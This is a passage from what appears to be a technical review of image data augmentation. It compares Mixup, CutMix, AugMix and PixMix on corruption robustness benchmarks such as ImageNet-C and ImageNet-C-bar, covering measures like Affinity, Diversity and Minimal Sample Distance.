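Other results also suggest that CutMix's clean accuracy does not depend on a hard border in the pixels. GMix beat CutMix by 0.2 to 1.4 points on all five CIFAR-100 networks that Park and colleagues trained. When Yun and colleagues pasted patches into the network's internal feature maps instead of the photographs, the clean error on ImageNet was 21.80%, against 21.40% for ordinary CutMix. They did not test that version on ImageNet-C. The masks in *FMix* are irregular instead of rectangular, but each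 pixel still comes from only one photograph, so the seam remains.

*VoronoiPatches* (Illium, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) moves small polygons around within one image, keeps the image's label, and can use a Gaussian filter to blur only the pixels along the polygon borders. Illium and colleagues tested the method with and without this smoothing, for every combination of three patch sizes and three numbers of patches, on ten broad ImageNet categories. This design isolates the effect of the border well, but they measured accuracy on ordinary test images and the variance and entropy of the predictions, not accuracy on corrupted images. They also describe MeshCut, which improves performance by drawing a grid of boundaries across training images, so artificial edges are not always harmful.

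Landgraf and Ulrich (2026), in *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, trained three convolutional networks and three transformers to label every pixel of street scenes, then tested them on the same scenes with artificial fog. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. In the densest fog, CutMix changed the overlap by between −0.020 and +0.032, and the six changes averaged almost exactly zero. They did not test the effect of seams, however, and a dependence on fine edges might not show up in fog.

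A decisive experiment would paste the same patches with the same labels, vary only the width of the border, and measure the error on each corruption. In the row of 224 pixels, turning each seam into a ramp 16 pixels wide leaves the longest wave with 99% of its strength and removes more than 99% of the energy in waves shorter than four pixels. If the error on noise stayed the same, the seam could not be the cause. None of the soft-edged methods above has been tested this way on corrupted images.

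## Diversity and realism of the augmented images

Pasted edges explain little of CutMix's weakness, and they cannot explain the gap between Mixup and AugMix, since neither method pastes anything. Hendrycks and colleagues, who designed AugMix, attribute its success to training images that vary widely (diversity) but still resemble the original data (realism), which they argue help a network cope with unfamiliar corruptions. The argument extends to Mixup and CutMix, which never rotate, distort or recolour a photograph and so add little variety of this kind. Mixup's blended images also don't look like photographs.

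The claim that more diverse augmented images improve corruption robustness holds up well on the CIFAR datasets and less well on ImageNet. The claim that the images should also be realistic mostly fails, because models trained on photographs blended with fractals are more robust than models trained with AugMix without its consistency loss.

### Affinity and Diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021) defined numerical measures of diversity and realism in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*. Both measures start from a network trained on unaltered images.

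Affinity = (ordinary network's accuracy on augmented validation images) / (its accuracy on clean validation images)

Diversity = (final training loss with the augmentation) / (final training loss without it)

If the ordinary network correctly classifies 90% of clean validation images, which are held back from training, and 72% of augmented ones, the Affinity is 72/90, or 0.8. An Affinity of 1 means that the augmentation hasn't changed the images in a way that affects the network's accuracy. If training ends with a loss of 0.3 on augmented images and 0.1 on clean ones, the Diversity is 0.3/0.1, or 3. The reasoning is that more varied images are harder to fit. Affinity measures closeness to the original data by a network's accuracy, which can differ from how real a picture looks to a person.

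Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured Affinity and Diversity for more than 200 augmentations each on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Neither measure predicted clean accuracy on its own. On CIFAR-10, Cutout with a 16-pixel square had an Affinity below 0.83 yet raised accuracy by more than two points. When they increased the share of images rotated by 60 degrees from 10% to 90%, Affinity fell steadily, but accuracy rose and then fell. They also found that an augmentation helps only if it increases the number of distinct training images.

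Affinity and Diversity predict accuracy better together than either does alone. In 99.1% of pairs of augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet, the augmentation with the higher accuracy also had higher Affinity, higher Diversity or both.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the more accurate augmentation would have the higher value on at least one measure in 75% of pairs even if accuracy, Affinity and Diversity were unrelated. This chance level is higher if high Diversity tends to come with low Affinity, and *DivAug* (2021), which proposes another measure of diversity, found such a tendency. If the two measures ranked augmentations in exactly opposite orders, the more accurate augmentation would have the higher value on one of them in every pair, whatever the accuracies were. The result is good evidence that an augmentation that is poor on both measures is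 a bad choice, but it doesn't show how to weigh one measure against the other.

### Mixup and CutMix on the two measures

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues added Mixup, AutoAugment and RandAugment (a simpler relative of AutoAugment) to their CIFAR-10 chart. Mixup had the highest Affinity of the three, so the ordinary network coped better with its blended images than with AutoAugment's rotations, colour changes and other operations, even though the AutoAugment images look more natural to a person. AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, so its robustness probably does not come from staying closer to the original data than Mixup does, although averaging the altered copies should bring its images somewhat closer to that data.

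CutMix is not one of the three, but Cutout gives a rough idea of where it might fall. Both methods remove part of the image, although CutMix replaces that part with a patch from another image, which may contain a second object.

Diversity is also hard to interpret for methods that mix labels, because it reflects the uncertainty in the label as well as the variety of the images. When the label is 50% dog and 50% cat, the lowest possible loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, which the network reaches by predicting exactly those shares. If λ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the two classes differ, the lowest possible average loss is 0.5, whereas a network trained on unmixed images can get close to zero on them. Mixup and CutMix would therefore have high Diversity even if the network predicted every mixed label exactly.

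Both measures were built to explain clean accuracy, but Affinity is also the ratio that other researchers use to measure how well a network withstands corruption. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested correctly classified about 29% of photographs with Gaussian noise and 76% of clean ones, so the noise, treated as an augmentation, has an Affinity of 0.38. For brightness, the Affinity is 0.89.

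For the network, noisy photographs are thus very far from the original data. An augmentation with high Affinity keeps the training images close to the clean ones, which may help clean accuracy but gives the network little training on images like the noisy ones. If so, the best balance of Affinity and Diversity for corrupted images would have lower Affinity than the best balance for clean ones. This is only a conjecture, because nobody seems to have plotted Affinity and Diversity against corruption error, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did for clean accuracy.

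### Variety and drift in AugMix

Hendrycks and colleagues observe that networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they see in training. Earlier researchers had found, for example, that training on some kinds of blur can fail to help with others. Training on a wide variety of alterations should make memorisation harder.

The simplest way to get variety is to apply several operations in a row, such as a rotation, a shear and then posterizing. Each extra operation makes many more results possible but also degrades the picture, so a long chain can produce an image that hardly resembles the original. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as drifting off the data manifold, the set of images that could plausibly belong to the dataset. AugMix limits this drift by keeping the chains short and averaging their outputs with the original. The original and the milder chains keep the object visible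 even if one chain damages it badly.

The AugMix paper tested the parts of its method separately on a Wide ResNet. The table gives average errors on corrupted images, in percent. AutoAugment uses a policy tuned for accuracy, with the operations that overlap with the test corruptions removed. The random chains use the same operations as AugMix, with types and strengths chosen at random.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
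|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| AutoAugment, tuned policy | 23.9 | 49.6 |
| Random chains | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random chains with consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Averaged chains, no consistency loss | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Full AugMix | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Random chains alone provided 9.9 of the 15.7 points that AugMix gained on CIFAR-10-C, and 9.7 of the 17.4 points on CIFAR-100-C. They also performed much better than the tuned policy, which suggests that variety matters more than choosing the best operations. The same network had an error of 22.3% on CIFAR-10-C with Mixup and 27.1% with CutMix, so randomly altering single images without blending them was more effective than either.

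Averaging the chains lowered the error by a further 3.5 to 4.9 points, depending on the dataset and whether the consistency loss was used. The consistency loss lowered it by 1.9 to 3.9 points.

Mixup and CutMix can form about 1.25 billion pairs from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and each pair can produce many different images, depending on λ or the position of the patch. But neither method shows the network the same dog tilted, stretched or with fewer shades of grey. Variety in how one object can look seems to help much more on corrupted images than the number of training images.

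On ImageNet, the random chains lowered mCE by only 4.5 points, compared with 7.9 for the tuned policy and 12.2 for AugMix, whereas on CIFAR they had beaten the tuned policy. The random chains may have done worse partly because of a shorter training schedule, since Hendrycks and colleagues name only AutoAugment and AugMix as training for 180 epochs. Even so, variety in the operations is probably not the main source of AugMix's gain on ImageNet.

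The experiments also leave the argument about drift largely untested. Averaging helped on CIFAR, which fits the argument, but an average of several altered copies is also a new kind of picture, so averaging may help by adding variety instead of limiting drift. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues found that changing AugMix's settings made little difference to mCE. These settings include the length and number of the chains, which should matter if drift were the main danger.

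### Manifold intrusion

A mixed image can also be misleading because it looks too much like real data, a problem Guo, Mao and Zhang named manifold intrusion. In their example, an equal blend of a handwritten 1 and 5 can look like an 8. Mixup labels the blend 50% "1" and 50% "5", but the training set also contains real 8s labeled "8", so the network learns from contradictory labels for nearly identical images.

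Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, state the problem formally. They assume that every valid image has exactly one correct class. Mixup trains the network's output F to satisfy

F(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂) = λF(x₁) + (1 − λ)F(x₂)

If x₁ and x₂ belong to different classes and the mixing weight λ is strictly between 0 and 1, the network is trained to divide the probability for their blend between the two classes. If the blend is also a valid image, the correct answer gives 100% to one class. No function can satisfy both requirements, so the network must fit at least one of them badly. Where the blends are not valid images, there is no conflict, and the extra requirement only makes it harder for the network to memorise its training set.

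*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) points out that identical blends can also receive different labels, even when they match no real image. Suppose that images are points on a line, with class A at 0, B at 4, C at 1 and D at 3. The midpoint of A and B is 2, and so is the midpoint of C and D, so the same point receives two different labels.

Guo and colleagues trained a network on a fifth of the CIFAR-100 images and found that some values of α made Mixup worse than no Mixup. They believe intrusion causes much of this harm, and their remedy, AdaMixUp, learns how to mix images. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) describes AdaMixUp as using two additional networks, one to predict whether a blend would intrude and another to propose the mixing proportions.

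But a bad choice of α can also hurt because heavily blended images are hard to fit, and the results for different values of α can't separate this effect from intrusion. Intrusion is easy to picture with digits, which are a few strokes on a plain background, but a blend of a bus and a heron is very unlikely to look like a photograph of some third thing.

Intrusion can occur without mixing two images. Hendrycks and colleagues show an example in which changing a bird's colours makes it appear to belong to a different class, and they chose AugMix's operations with this risk in mind. They also suggest that intrusion may be why adding Mixup to AugMix raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%.

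Intrusion does not explain the differences between Mixup and CutMix. It should cause underfitting and so raise clean error, but Mixup usually lowers clean error. Intrusion should also harm Mixup more than CutMix, because Mixup's smooth blends should be more likely to pass for real photographs than CutMix images, which contain a rectangle from another scene. Yet Mixup is the more robust of the two.

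### Features learned from blended and pasted images

*FMix* gives an explanation that fits CutMix better. It argues that blending two images everywhere (interpolation) changes what a network learns, while cutting and pasting (masking) mostly preserves it. In a CutMix image, the small area that a convolutional filter covers nearly always comes from a single photograph, as in ordinary training, whereas in a Mixup image it always contains two.

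To test this, the experiment used variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild the image from the code. The procedure was:

1. Train one VAE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on augmented ones.
2. Encode the real test images with the VAE trained on augmented images, and estimate the mutual information between images and codes, which is how much the code reduces one's uncertainty about the image.
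3. Repeat step 2 with the test images as the ordinary VAE rebuilds them, which keeps only what the ordinary VAE has learned to represent.

The information shared by the two VAEs' codes lies between the results of steps 2 and 3, up to approximation error in the estimates. If it is high, a model learns much the same thing from the augmented images as from the real ones. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1.1.

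| VAE trained on | Information about real test images | Information about rebuilt test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 78.05 | 74.40 |
| Mixup images | 70.38 | 68.58 |
| CutMix images | 83.17 | 79.46 |
| FMix images | 83.67 | 80.28 |

Mixup reduced the information by about eight units in the first column and six in the second, while CutMix and FMix increased it by at least five in both. These differences are several times the spread between runs. *FMix* interprets Mixup's reduction as compression, meaning that a network trained with Mixup discards details specific to individual images and keeps more general features. With masking, the network keeps those details but cannot easily memorise whole images, because it rarely sees the same combination twice.

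CutMix increased the information beyond that of ordinary training, which is slightly odd because the two figures should be about equal if pasting only preserved the original data. An image containing pieces of two scenes takes more information to describe than an image of one scene, so the VAE may have learned a richer code.

Because a VAE learns to rebuild images rather than classify them, it may learn different features from a classifier. *FMix* therefore also checks trained classifiers using Grad-CAM, which maps how much each region of an image contributes to a prediction. The total contribution over the CIFAR-10 test set was 146 for the ordinary network, 162 for Mixup and 131 for CutMix, so Mixup and CutMix were again on opposite sides of ordinary training. But a larger total could reflect use of more features or stronger reactions to the same ones.

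A further comparison used a ResNet-101 and ImageNet-A, a collection of unedited photographs chosen because ImageNet networks misclassify them. After only 90 epochs of training, with α = 1 for both methods, neither improved clean accuracy, which was 77.28% for the ordinary network, 76.92% for CutMix and 75.89% for Mixup. On ImageNet-A the order reversed, with 4.08% for the ordinary network, 6.92% for CutMix and 8.69% for Mixup. *FMix* treats the ImageNet-A score as a sign of how much a network differs from the ordinary one, and by this measure too Mixup differed more than CutMix.

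This account suggests why CutMix mainly affects clean accuracy. If a CutMix network uses much the same features as an ordinary network but memorises less, it should classify clean photographs better. When noise or fog damages those features, it should lose about as much accuracy as the ordinary one. Mixup changes the features themselves, so it could also change robustness.

Other groups' results also fit the division between interpolation and masking. In *RandoMix* (2022), a large Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 had almost the same clean error with Mixup (17.49%) and CutMix (17.46%), but its error on corrupted images was 41.67% with Mixup and 52.91% with CutMix. Park and colleagues tested intermediate amounts of blending with HMix, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 peaked at settings close to CutMix.

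| HMix setting (share of the cut region that is a hard box) | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (Mixup) | 77.21 |
| 0.25 | 78.05 |
| 0.5 | 79.25 |
| 0.75 | 79.43 |
| 1 (CutMix) | 78.66 |

Mostly masking was therefore best for clean accuracy here, whereas pure interpolation had the lowest error in their ImageNet-C test.

The account cannot explain two other results. First, if CutMix preserved the ordinary features, it should do no worse than standard training on corrupted images, but it raised corruption error on CIFAR-100 by 1.5 to 4.7 points in the three experiments described earlier. Second, CutMix and FMix are almost identical on the information measure but differ in robustness. *S²-FracMix* (2026) compares several mixing methods on a ResNet-18 and reports 46.66% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C for CutMix and 50.58% for FMix, although CutMix was slightly better on clean images (79.45%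 against 78.91%). The pasted edge doesn't explain the difference either, because both methods use hard-edged masks and FMix's irregular outlines are probably longer than CutMix's rectangles. The amount of information a network keeps about real images is therefore at best a loose guide to its performance on corrupted ones.

### Fractals and feature visualisations in PixMix

PixMix is the most direct challenge to the idea that training images should be realistic. It blends photographs with 14,230 fractals from an art-sharing website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic pictures that each maximise the response of one unit in a neural network. The visualisations come from the early layers of several networks and look like dense, repetitive patterns.

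*PixMix* gives the procedure for each training image:

1. Start with the original image or, half of the time, with a version altered by one operation such as rotating, solarizing or posterizing.
2. Choose a number of mixing rounds at random, from zero to four.
3. In each round, take either a freshly altered copy of the original or a picture from the mixing set, and combine it with the current image by adding or by multiplying.
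4. Keep the original label.

In Mixup and AugMix, the weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average. In PixMix, the weights need not add up to 1, so the picture can become brighter or darker overall. PixMix also has no consistency loss.

Its designers argue that complexity matters as well as variety. Random noise is unpredictable but unstructured, whereas a fractal has structure at many scales. They tested this by replacing the fractals and feature visualisations with other pictures and retraining a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. The table gives errors in percent. Its first three rows are for comparison, and the AugMix row leaves out the consistency loss.

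| Training or source of mixed-in pictures | Clean error | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21.3 | 50.0 |
| Mixup | 21.1 | 48.0 |
| AugMix without consistency loss | 20.6 | 35.4 |
| Altered versions of the same image only | 19.9 | 34.1 |
| Real photographs from the internet | 19.6 | 34.5 |
| Three older sets of synthetic images | 20.4 to 21.3 | 36.1 to 37.3 |
| FractalDB (computer-generated, black and white) | 20.3 | 33.9 |
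| Colour fractals | 20.3 | 32.3 |
| Feature visualisations | 21.5 | 30.3 |
| Fractals and feature visualisations (standard PixMix) | 20.3 | 30.5 |
| Standard PixMix set, without altered copies in the mixing rounds | 20.6 | 31.1 |

PixMix images look less like photographs than Mixup images do, yet PixMix's error on corrupted images was 17.5 points lower than Mixup's. It was also 4.9 points lower than that of AugMix, whose images stay much closer to the original. If robustness depended on realism, PixMix should have had the highest error of the three.

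Mixing in real photographs lowered clean error to 19.6%, the lowest in the table, but its 34.5% error on corrupted images was no better than the 34.1% from mixing an image only with altered versions of itself. Mixing in feature visualisations, the least photographic source, gave the lowest error on corrupted images but a slightly higher clean error than standard training. This resembles the contrast between CutMix, which uses unaltered pieces of photographs and mainly helps clean accuracy, and methods that help mainly on corrupted images.

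The resemblance is tentative, because a clean difference of 0.3 points is only 30 test images and each figure may come from a single training run. PixMix's corrupted error ranged from 30.5% to 31.6% as the number of mixing rounds and the mixing strength changed, so gaps of a point or less in corrupted error mean little. The gap of about four points between feature visualisations and real photographs is more reliable.

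Being unrealistic isn't enough to make a picture helpful. The three older synthetic sets did worse than using no outside pictures. Among the fractals, the colour ones that people had chosen for their appearance did somewhat better than the plain black-and-white ones, which is consistent with the emphasis on complexity. However, the experiment has no numerical measure of complexity, so the ranking of the sources could have other explanations, including that some of them resemble the test corruptions.

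The table also shows that the gains from the two ingredients largely overlap. Mixing in only altered copies of the same image removed 15.9 points of error, and mixing in only fractals and feature visualisations removed 18.9, but using both removed 19.5. The result for altered copies matters most for comparing AugMix with Mixup, because it shows that a network can become far more robust without content from a second image. It also agrees with the AugMix component test, in which random operations on single images produced most of the gain on CIFAR.

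PixMix also had a lower mCE than Mixup and AugMix on ImageNet, so its success is not limited to tiny images. However, the tests of different mixing sources cover only CIFAR-100.

### What remains of the realism premise

"Realistic" can mean that an image could pass for a photograph, or that it still shows the object its label names. The first meaning does not explain robustness. PixMix does best on corrupted images even though its training images don't look like photographs. Mixup has a higher Affinity than AutoAugment but is much less robust than AugMix. CutMix keeps every small region natural but does not improve performance on corrupted images.

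Images that look like photographs may improve clean accuracy, but only slightly, as the PixMix test with internet photographs suggests. *IPMix* (2023), which proposes another label-preserving augmentation, reports average clean errors on CIFAR-10 of 3.9% for Mixup, 3.8% for CutMix, 4.1% for AugMix and 4.0% for PixMix, compared with 4.2% for standard training. These four methods produce very different-looking images, yet their errors are within 0.3 points of each other.

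The second meaning is more plausible. A network learns little from a picture too distorted for anyone to name the object, and it learns something false if changed colours make one bird look like another species. AugMix and PixMix both limit the number of operations, and AugMix always gives the original image some weight. But the evidence that keeping the object recognisable improves corruption robustness is indirect. Averaging with the original may help for other reasons, and none of these experiments varied how recognisable the object was while keeping image variety fixed.

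## Resemblance between training images and test corruptions

An augmentation that alters images in many ways may happen to produce some that look like the test corruptions. Its benefit may therefore come from this resemblance rather than from diversity itself. If so, an augmentation helps against a corruption to the extent that some of its training images look like that corruption to the network. AugMix's advantage would then depend partly on which 15 corruptions ImageNet-C contains, and it should shrink on a different set. Experiments support this explanation fairly well for AugMix, but the evidence for Mixup and CutMix is less direct.

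Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) began with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each on one kind of alteration other than motion blur, and overlaid several randomly altered copies of each image as AugMix does. The networks trained on geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better on motion-blurred images than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour changes did no better.

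Mixing an image with shifted copies of itself helps because the result resembles motion blur. For example, averaging the pixel row 0, 0, 90, 0, 0 with copies shifted one and two pixels to the right gives 0, 0, 30, 30, 30. A bright dot smears in the same way when the camera moves steadily sideways while the shutter is open.

### Minimal Sample Distance

Comparing pixels is a poor way to measure this kind of resemblance, because two samples of Gaussian noise differ at nearly every pixel but look alike. Mintun and colleagues instead compared what the alterations do to a network's features. They took a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with only the default augmentation and read off its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it calculates the category probabilities. For a transform t, which can be an augmentation or a corruption, they computed

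f(t) = average over images x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

where f̂(x) is the network's list of numbers for image x. Subtracting f̂(x) removes most of the effect of what the picture shows and leaves the typical shift that the transform causes. Two transforms are similar if their shifts are close together.

An augmentation method produces many transforms, so its distance from a corruption can be defined in several ways. Because a network can learn from rare examples, Mintun and colleagues rejected the distance between the average shift of the method's transforms and the average shift of the corruption. They trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero.

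They therefore used the nearest augmentation, which gives the Minimal Sample Distance (MSD):

MSD = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

Here A is a large random sample of the method's transforms, c runs over random versions of the corruption, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance. In the experiments, A had 100,000 transforms, and the averages used 100 images and 100 versions of the corruption.

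Suppose that the hidden layer had only two numbers and that a corruption's average shift was (6, 0).

| Method | Shifts of four sampled transforms | Distance between averages | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | (5, 1), (−3, 4), (1, −5), (−3, 0) | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Narrow | (2, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1), (3, −1) | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The narrow method is closer to the corruption on average, but only the broad method has a transform that nearly reproduces it. A broad method can also have a low MSD to several very different corruptions at once, which would be impossible if the averages had to match.

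### Correlation with error

AugMix uses nine basic operations, five geometric and four that change colours. Mintun and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible subsets of these operations, and measured the MSD and the error for every corruption in CIFAR-10-C. They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between MSD and error, which is 1 if both put the 512 subsets in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

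The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86) and lowest for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is hard to capture because it is a single statistic that varies widely between images. Computing the features with a different network design gave similar correlations for most corruptions.

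Individual operations affected MSD in intuitive ways. Solarizing puts bright pixels where the photograph had none, much as impulse noise does. Methods that included solarizing had a much lower MSD to impulse noise but a similar MSD to motion blur, and the reverse was true for horizontal shifts.

These correlations don't fully separate resemblance from diversity. A method with more operations has more chances to produce a transform close to a corruption, so its MSD should be low even if its lower error came from variety alone. Another experiment by Mintun and colleagues separates the two better. They drew 100,000 transforms from AugMix, ranked them by their distance from the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on a small, fixed subset, without the consistency loss.

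- About 1,000 randomly chosen transforms were enough to match ordinary AugMix, which would use about 5 million in a training run.
- About 100 of the closest transforms were enough to do better than ordinary AugMix, though the improvement was only around one percentage point.
- The farthest transforms raised the error by around five points.

All these transforms came from the same nine operations, so the choice of operations cannot explain the difference. The farthest transforms may also differ in other ways, such as being unusually strong or weak. Still, the result suggests that a modest number of varied transforms is enough, as long as some are close to the test corruptions.

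A close augmentation seems to help partly by adapting the network to the overall statistics of corrupted images. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales layer inputs using means and variances recorded during training. Mintun and colleagues took a network trained without AugMix's operations and updated only these statistics to fit the augmented images. The resulting error still correlated with MSD, although less strongly than after full training.

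### Excluding overlapping operations

One could object that AugMix never trains on a test corruption, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C.

The exclusions prevent the most direct overlap, but the shift and solarizing examples show that training images can still resemble the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues argue that researchers should treat similar transforms with the same care as identical ones. They found that lower MSD also went with lower error for several published methods, including AugMix. Some similarities were hard to foresee. For example, Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of an image, came close to glass blur because glass blur shuffles nearby pixels at random and so behaves more like noise than blur.

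They compare the augmentations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set, as in ordinary machine learning. Both sets are tiny, with around ten basic operations for training and 15 corruptions for testing. They argue that researchers who choose an augmentation by its ImageNet-C score can easily fit those 15 corruptions and learn little about others. They also argue that the four extra corruptions Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning do not solve this, because those four resemble the other 15.

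This objection only partly undermines AugMix. Cameras can produce motion blur, so a network that copes with it is still useful, even if it learned to do so by training on overlaid copies. The remaining question is how much of the improvement carries over to corruptions that look different.

### How ImageNet-C-bar was built

To find out, Mintun and colleagues built a test set from corruptions that are far from those in ImageNet-C:

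1. Adapt 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns, each at ten severities, and check that a person can still interpret the images.
2. Sample 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten of the corruptions at five severities. Keep the average error of an ordinary network within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. For each corruption in a candidate set, measure the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, and average these distances.
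4. Rank the 30 corruptions by how much each contributes to this average, and keep the top ten.

Step 2 stops the procedure from simply picking the harshest corruptions. Step 3 uses the distance between averages, not MSD, because it compares corruptions with other corruptions and neither side needs to be broad. All the measurements came from networks trained with default augmentation, so the procedure did not select corruptions for being hard for AugMix or competing methods.

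The ten corruptions are blue-noise samples (which scatter dark pixels), plasma noise, a checkerboard that covers parts of the image, concentric sine waves, single-frequency noise, brown noise, Perlin noise, sparkles, inverse sparkles and caustic refraction (which warps the image). A CIFAR-10 version, made in the same way, shares five of these and adds others, such as circular motion blur and ripples.

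The table gives plain error rates for a ResNet-50, in percent, and the gains are reductions in error compared with standard training. Stylized-ImageNet redraws training photographs in artistic styles, ANT trains on noise that a second network learns to make difficult, and DeepAugment alters an image's representation inside a network.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
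|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C. AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept about 60% of its gain on the new corruptions and Patch Gaussian only an eighth. This fits the resemblance explanation, since Patch Gaussian trains on a single kind of noise and AugMix on a broad mixture. Other groups had already trained the networks in the last three rows with different settings, so comparisons with them are rougher.

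Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other things, such as more training data or a different design. Error rose on the new set for some and fell for others, so the set is not simply harder for robust networks. A transformer's error fell from 44.5% to 41.1%, while the error of a network trained on a very large collection of loosely labelled pictures rose from 38.1% to 39.2%.

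Nearly half of AugMix's remaining gain came from blue-noise samples, on which its error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues admit that this corruption is similar in concept to impulse noise, so their distance measure may have failed here. Without blue-noise samples and the checkerboard, AugMix's error is 54.3%, compared with 57.4% for standard training, while AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have about the same error as standard training.

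On CIFAR-10, AugMix's error was 11.1% on the usual corruptions and 16.0% on the new ones, against about 27% for standard training on both. The gain was smaller on the new corruptions, 11.1 points instead of 15.9, but still very large. Resemblance to the benchmark explains part of AugMix's success on CIFAR-10, but a network that had learned only the 15 standard corruptions would not improve this much on ten others.

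### Mixup, CutMix and AugMix on ImageNet-C-bar

Mintun and colleagues did not test Mixup, and note that its altered labels make it hard to isolate the effect of the altered images. *PixMix* tested Mixup, CutMix, and AugMix without the consistency loss. The table gives plain errors on ImageNet-C-bar in percent. The standard network's error is three percentage points higher than in the experiment above, possibly because Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory instead of loading saved, compressed files, a difference they warn can change the results. Errors can therefore be compared reliably only within each experiment.

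| Corruption | Standard | CutMix | AugMix | Mixup | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-noise samples | 62 | 64 | 51 | 58 | 40 |
| Plasma noise | 77 | 77 | 71 | 68 | 48 |
| Checkerboard | 55 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 48 |
| Concentric sine waves | 86 | 85 | 83 | 80 | 48 |
| Single-frequency noise | 80 | 80 | 76 | 72 | 47 |
| Brown noise | 45 | 46 | 42 | 38 | 34 |
| Perlin noise | 41 | 41 | 38 | 36 | 37 |
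| Sparkles | 38 | 35 | 36 | 35 | 33 |
| Inverse sparkles | 78 | 75 | 75 | 71 | 65 |
| Caustic refraction | 48 | 47 | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| Average | 61.0 | 59.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 44.3 |

AugMix beat Mixup by 1.7 points of mCE on ImageNet-C, but Mixup beat AugMix by 1.5 points of plain error on ImageNet-C-bar. Mixup did better on eight of the ten corruptions, and its largest leads were four points each, on single-frequency noise, brown noise and inverse sparkles. AugMix did better by one point on the checkerboard and by seven on blue-noise samples, which resemble impulse noise.

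These results suggest that AugMix's small lead on ImageNet-C in this experiment depended on the choice of corruptions. They don't show that Mixup is better than AugMix on unfamiliar corruptions in general, because both gaps are small and each method was tested with one network.

The CIFAR results in *PixMix* are less favourable to Mixup, as these errors in percent show:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar |
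|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.4 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Mixup | 21.0 | 22.1 | 48.0 | 49.8 |
| CutMix | 26.5 | 25.4 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| AugMix | 12.4 | 16.4 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| PixMix | 9.5 | 13.6 | 30.5 | 36.7 |

When the corruptions changed, AugMix's lead over Mixup shrank from 8.6 to 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and from 12.6 to 8.6 points on CIFAR-100. About two thirds of the lead remained, so the resemblance between AugMix's training images and the standard corruptions can't be the main reason for its lead on small images.

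CutMix changed in the other direction. On CIFAR-100 it raised the error by 1.5 points on the standard corruptions but lowered it by 2.4 points on the new ones, where it matched Mixup. Cutout, which also hides part of the picture, raised the error by 1.5 points on the standard set and lowered it by 1.8 points on the new one. A researcher who tested only on the new corruptions would have concluded that CutMix makes a CIFAR-100 network slightly more robust.

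PixMix had by far the lowest average error on ImageNet-C-bar, and most of its gain came from a few corruptions. Its error was 38 points lower than the standard network's on concentric sine waves, 33 points lower on single-frequency noise and 29 points lower on plasma noise. ImageNet-C-bar was designed to differ from ImageNet-C, but not from the fractals and repetitive patterns that PixMix blends into its training images. Gains this large make it likely that some resemblance helped here too, though *PixMix* does not measure it.

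### Mixup's likeness to frost, fog and contrast

Resemblance may also explain why Mixup's gains on ImageNet-C were uneven. Mixup helped most on contrast, frost and Gaussian noise, and little or not at all on glass blur, zoom blur and elastic transformation. Each of the first three corruptions can be compared with what Mixup does to an image.

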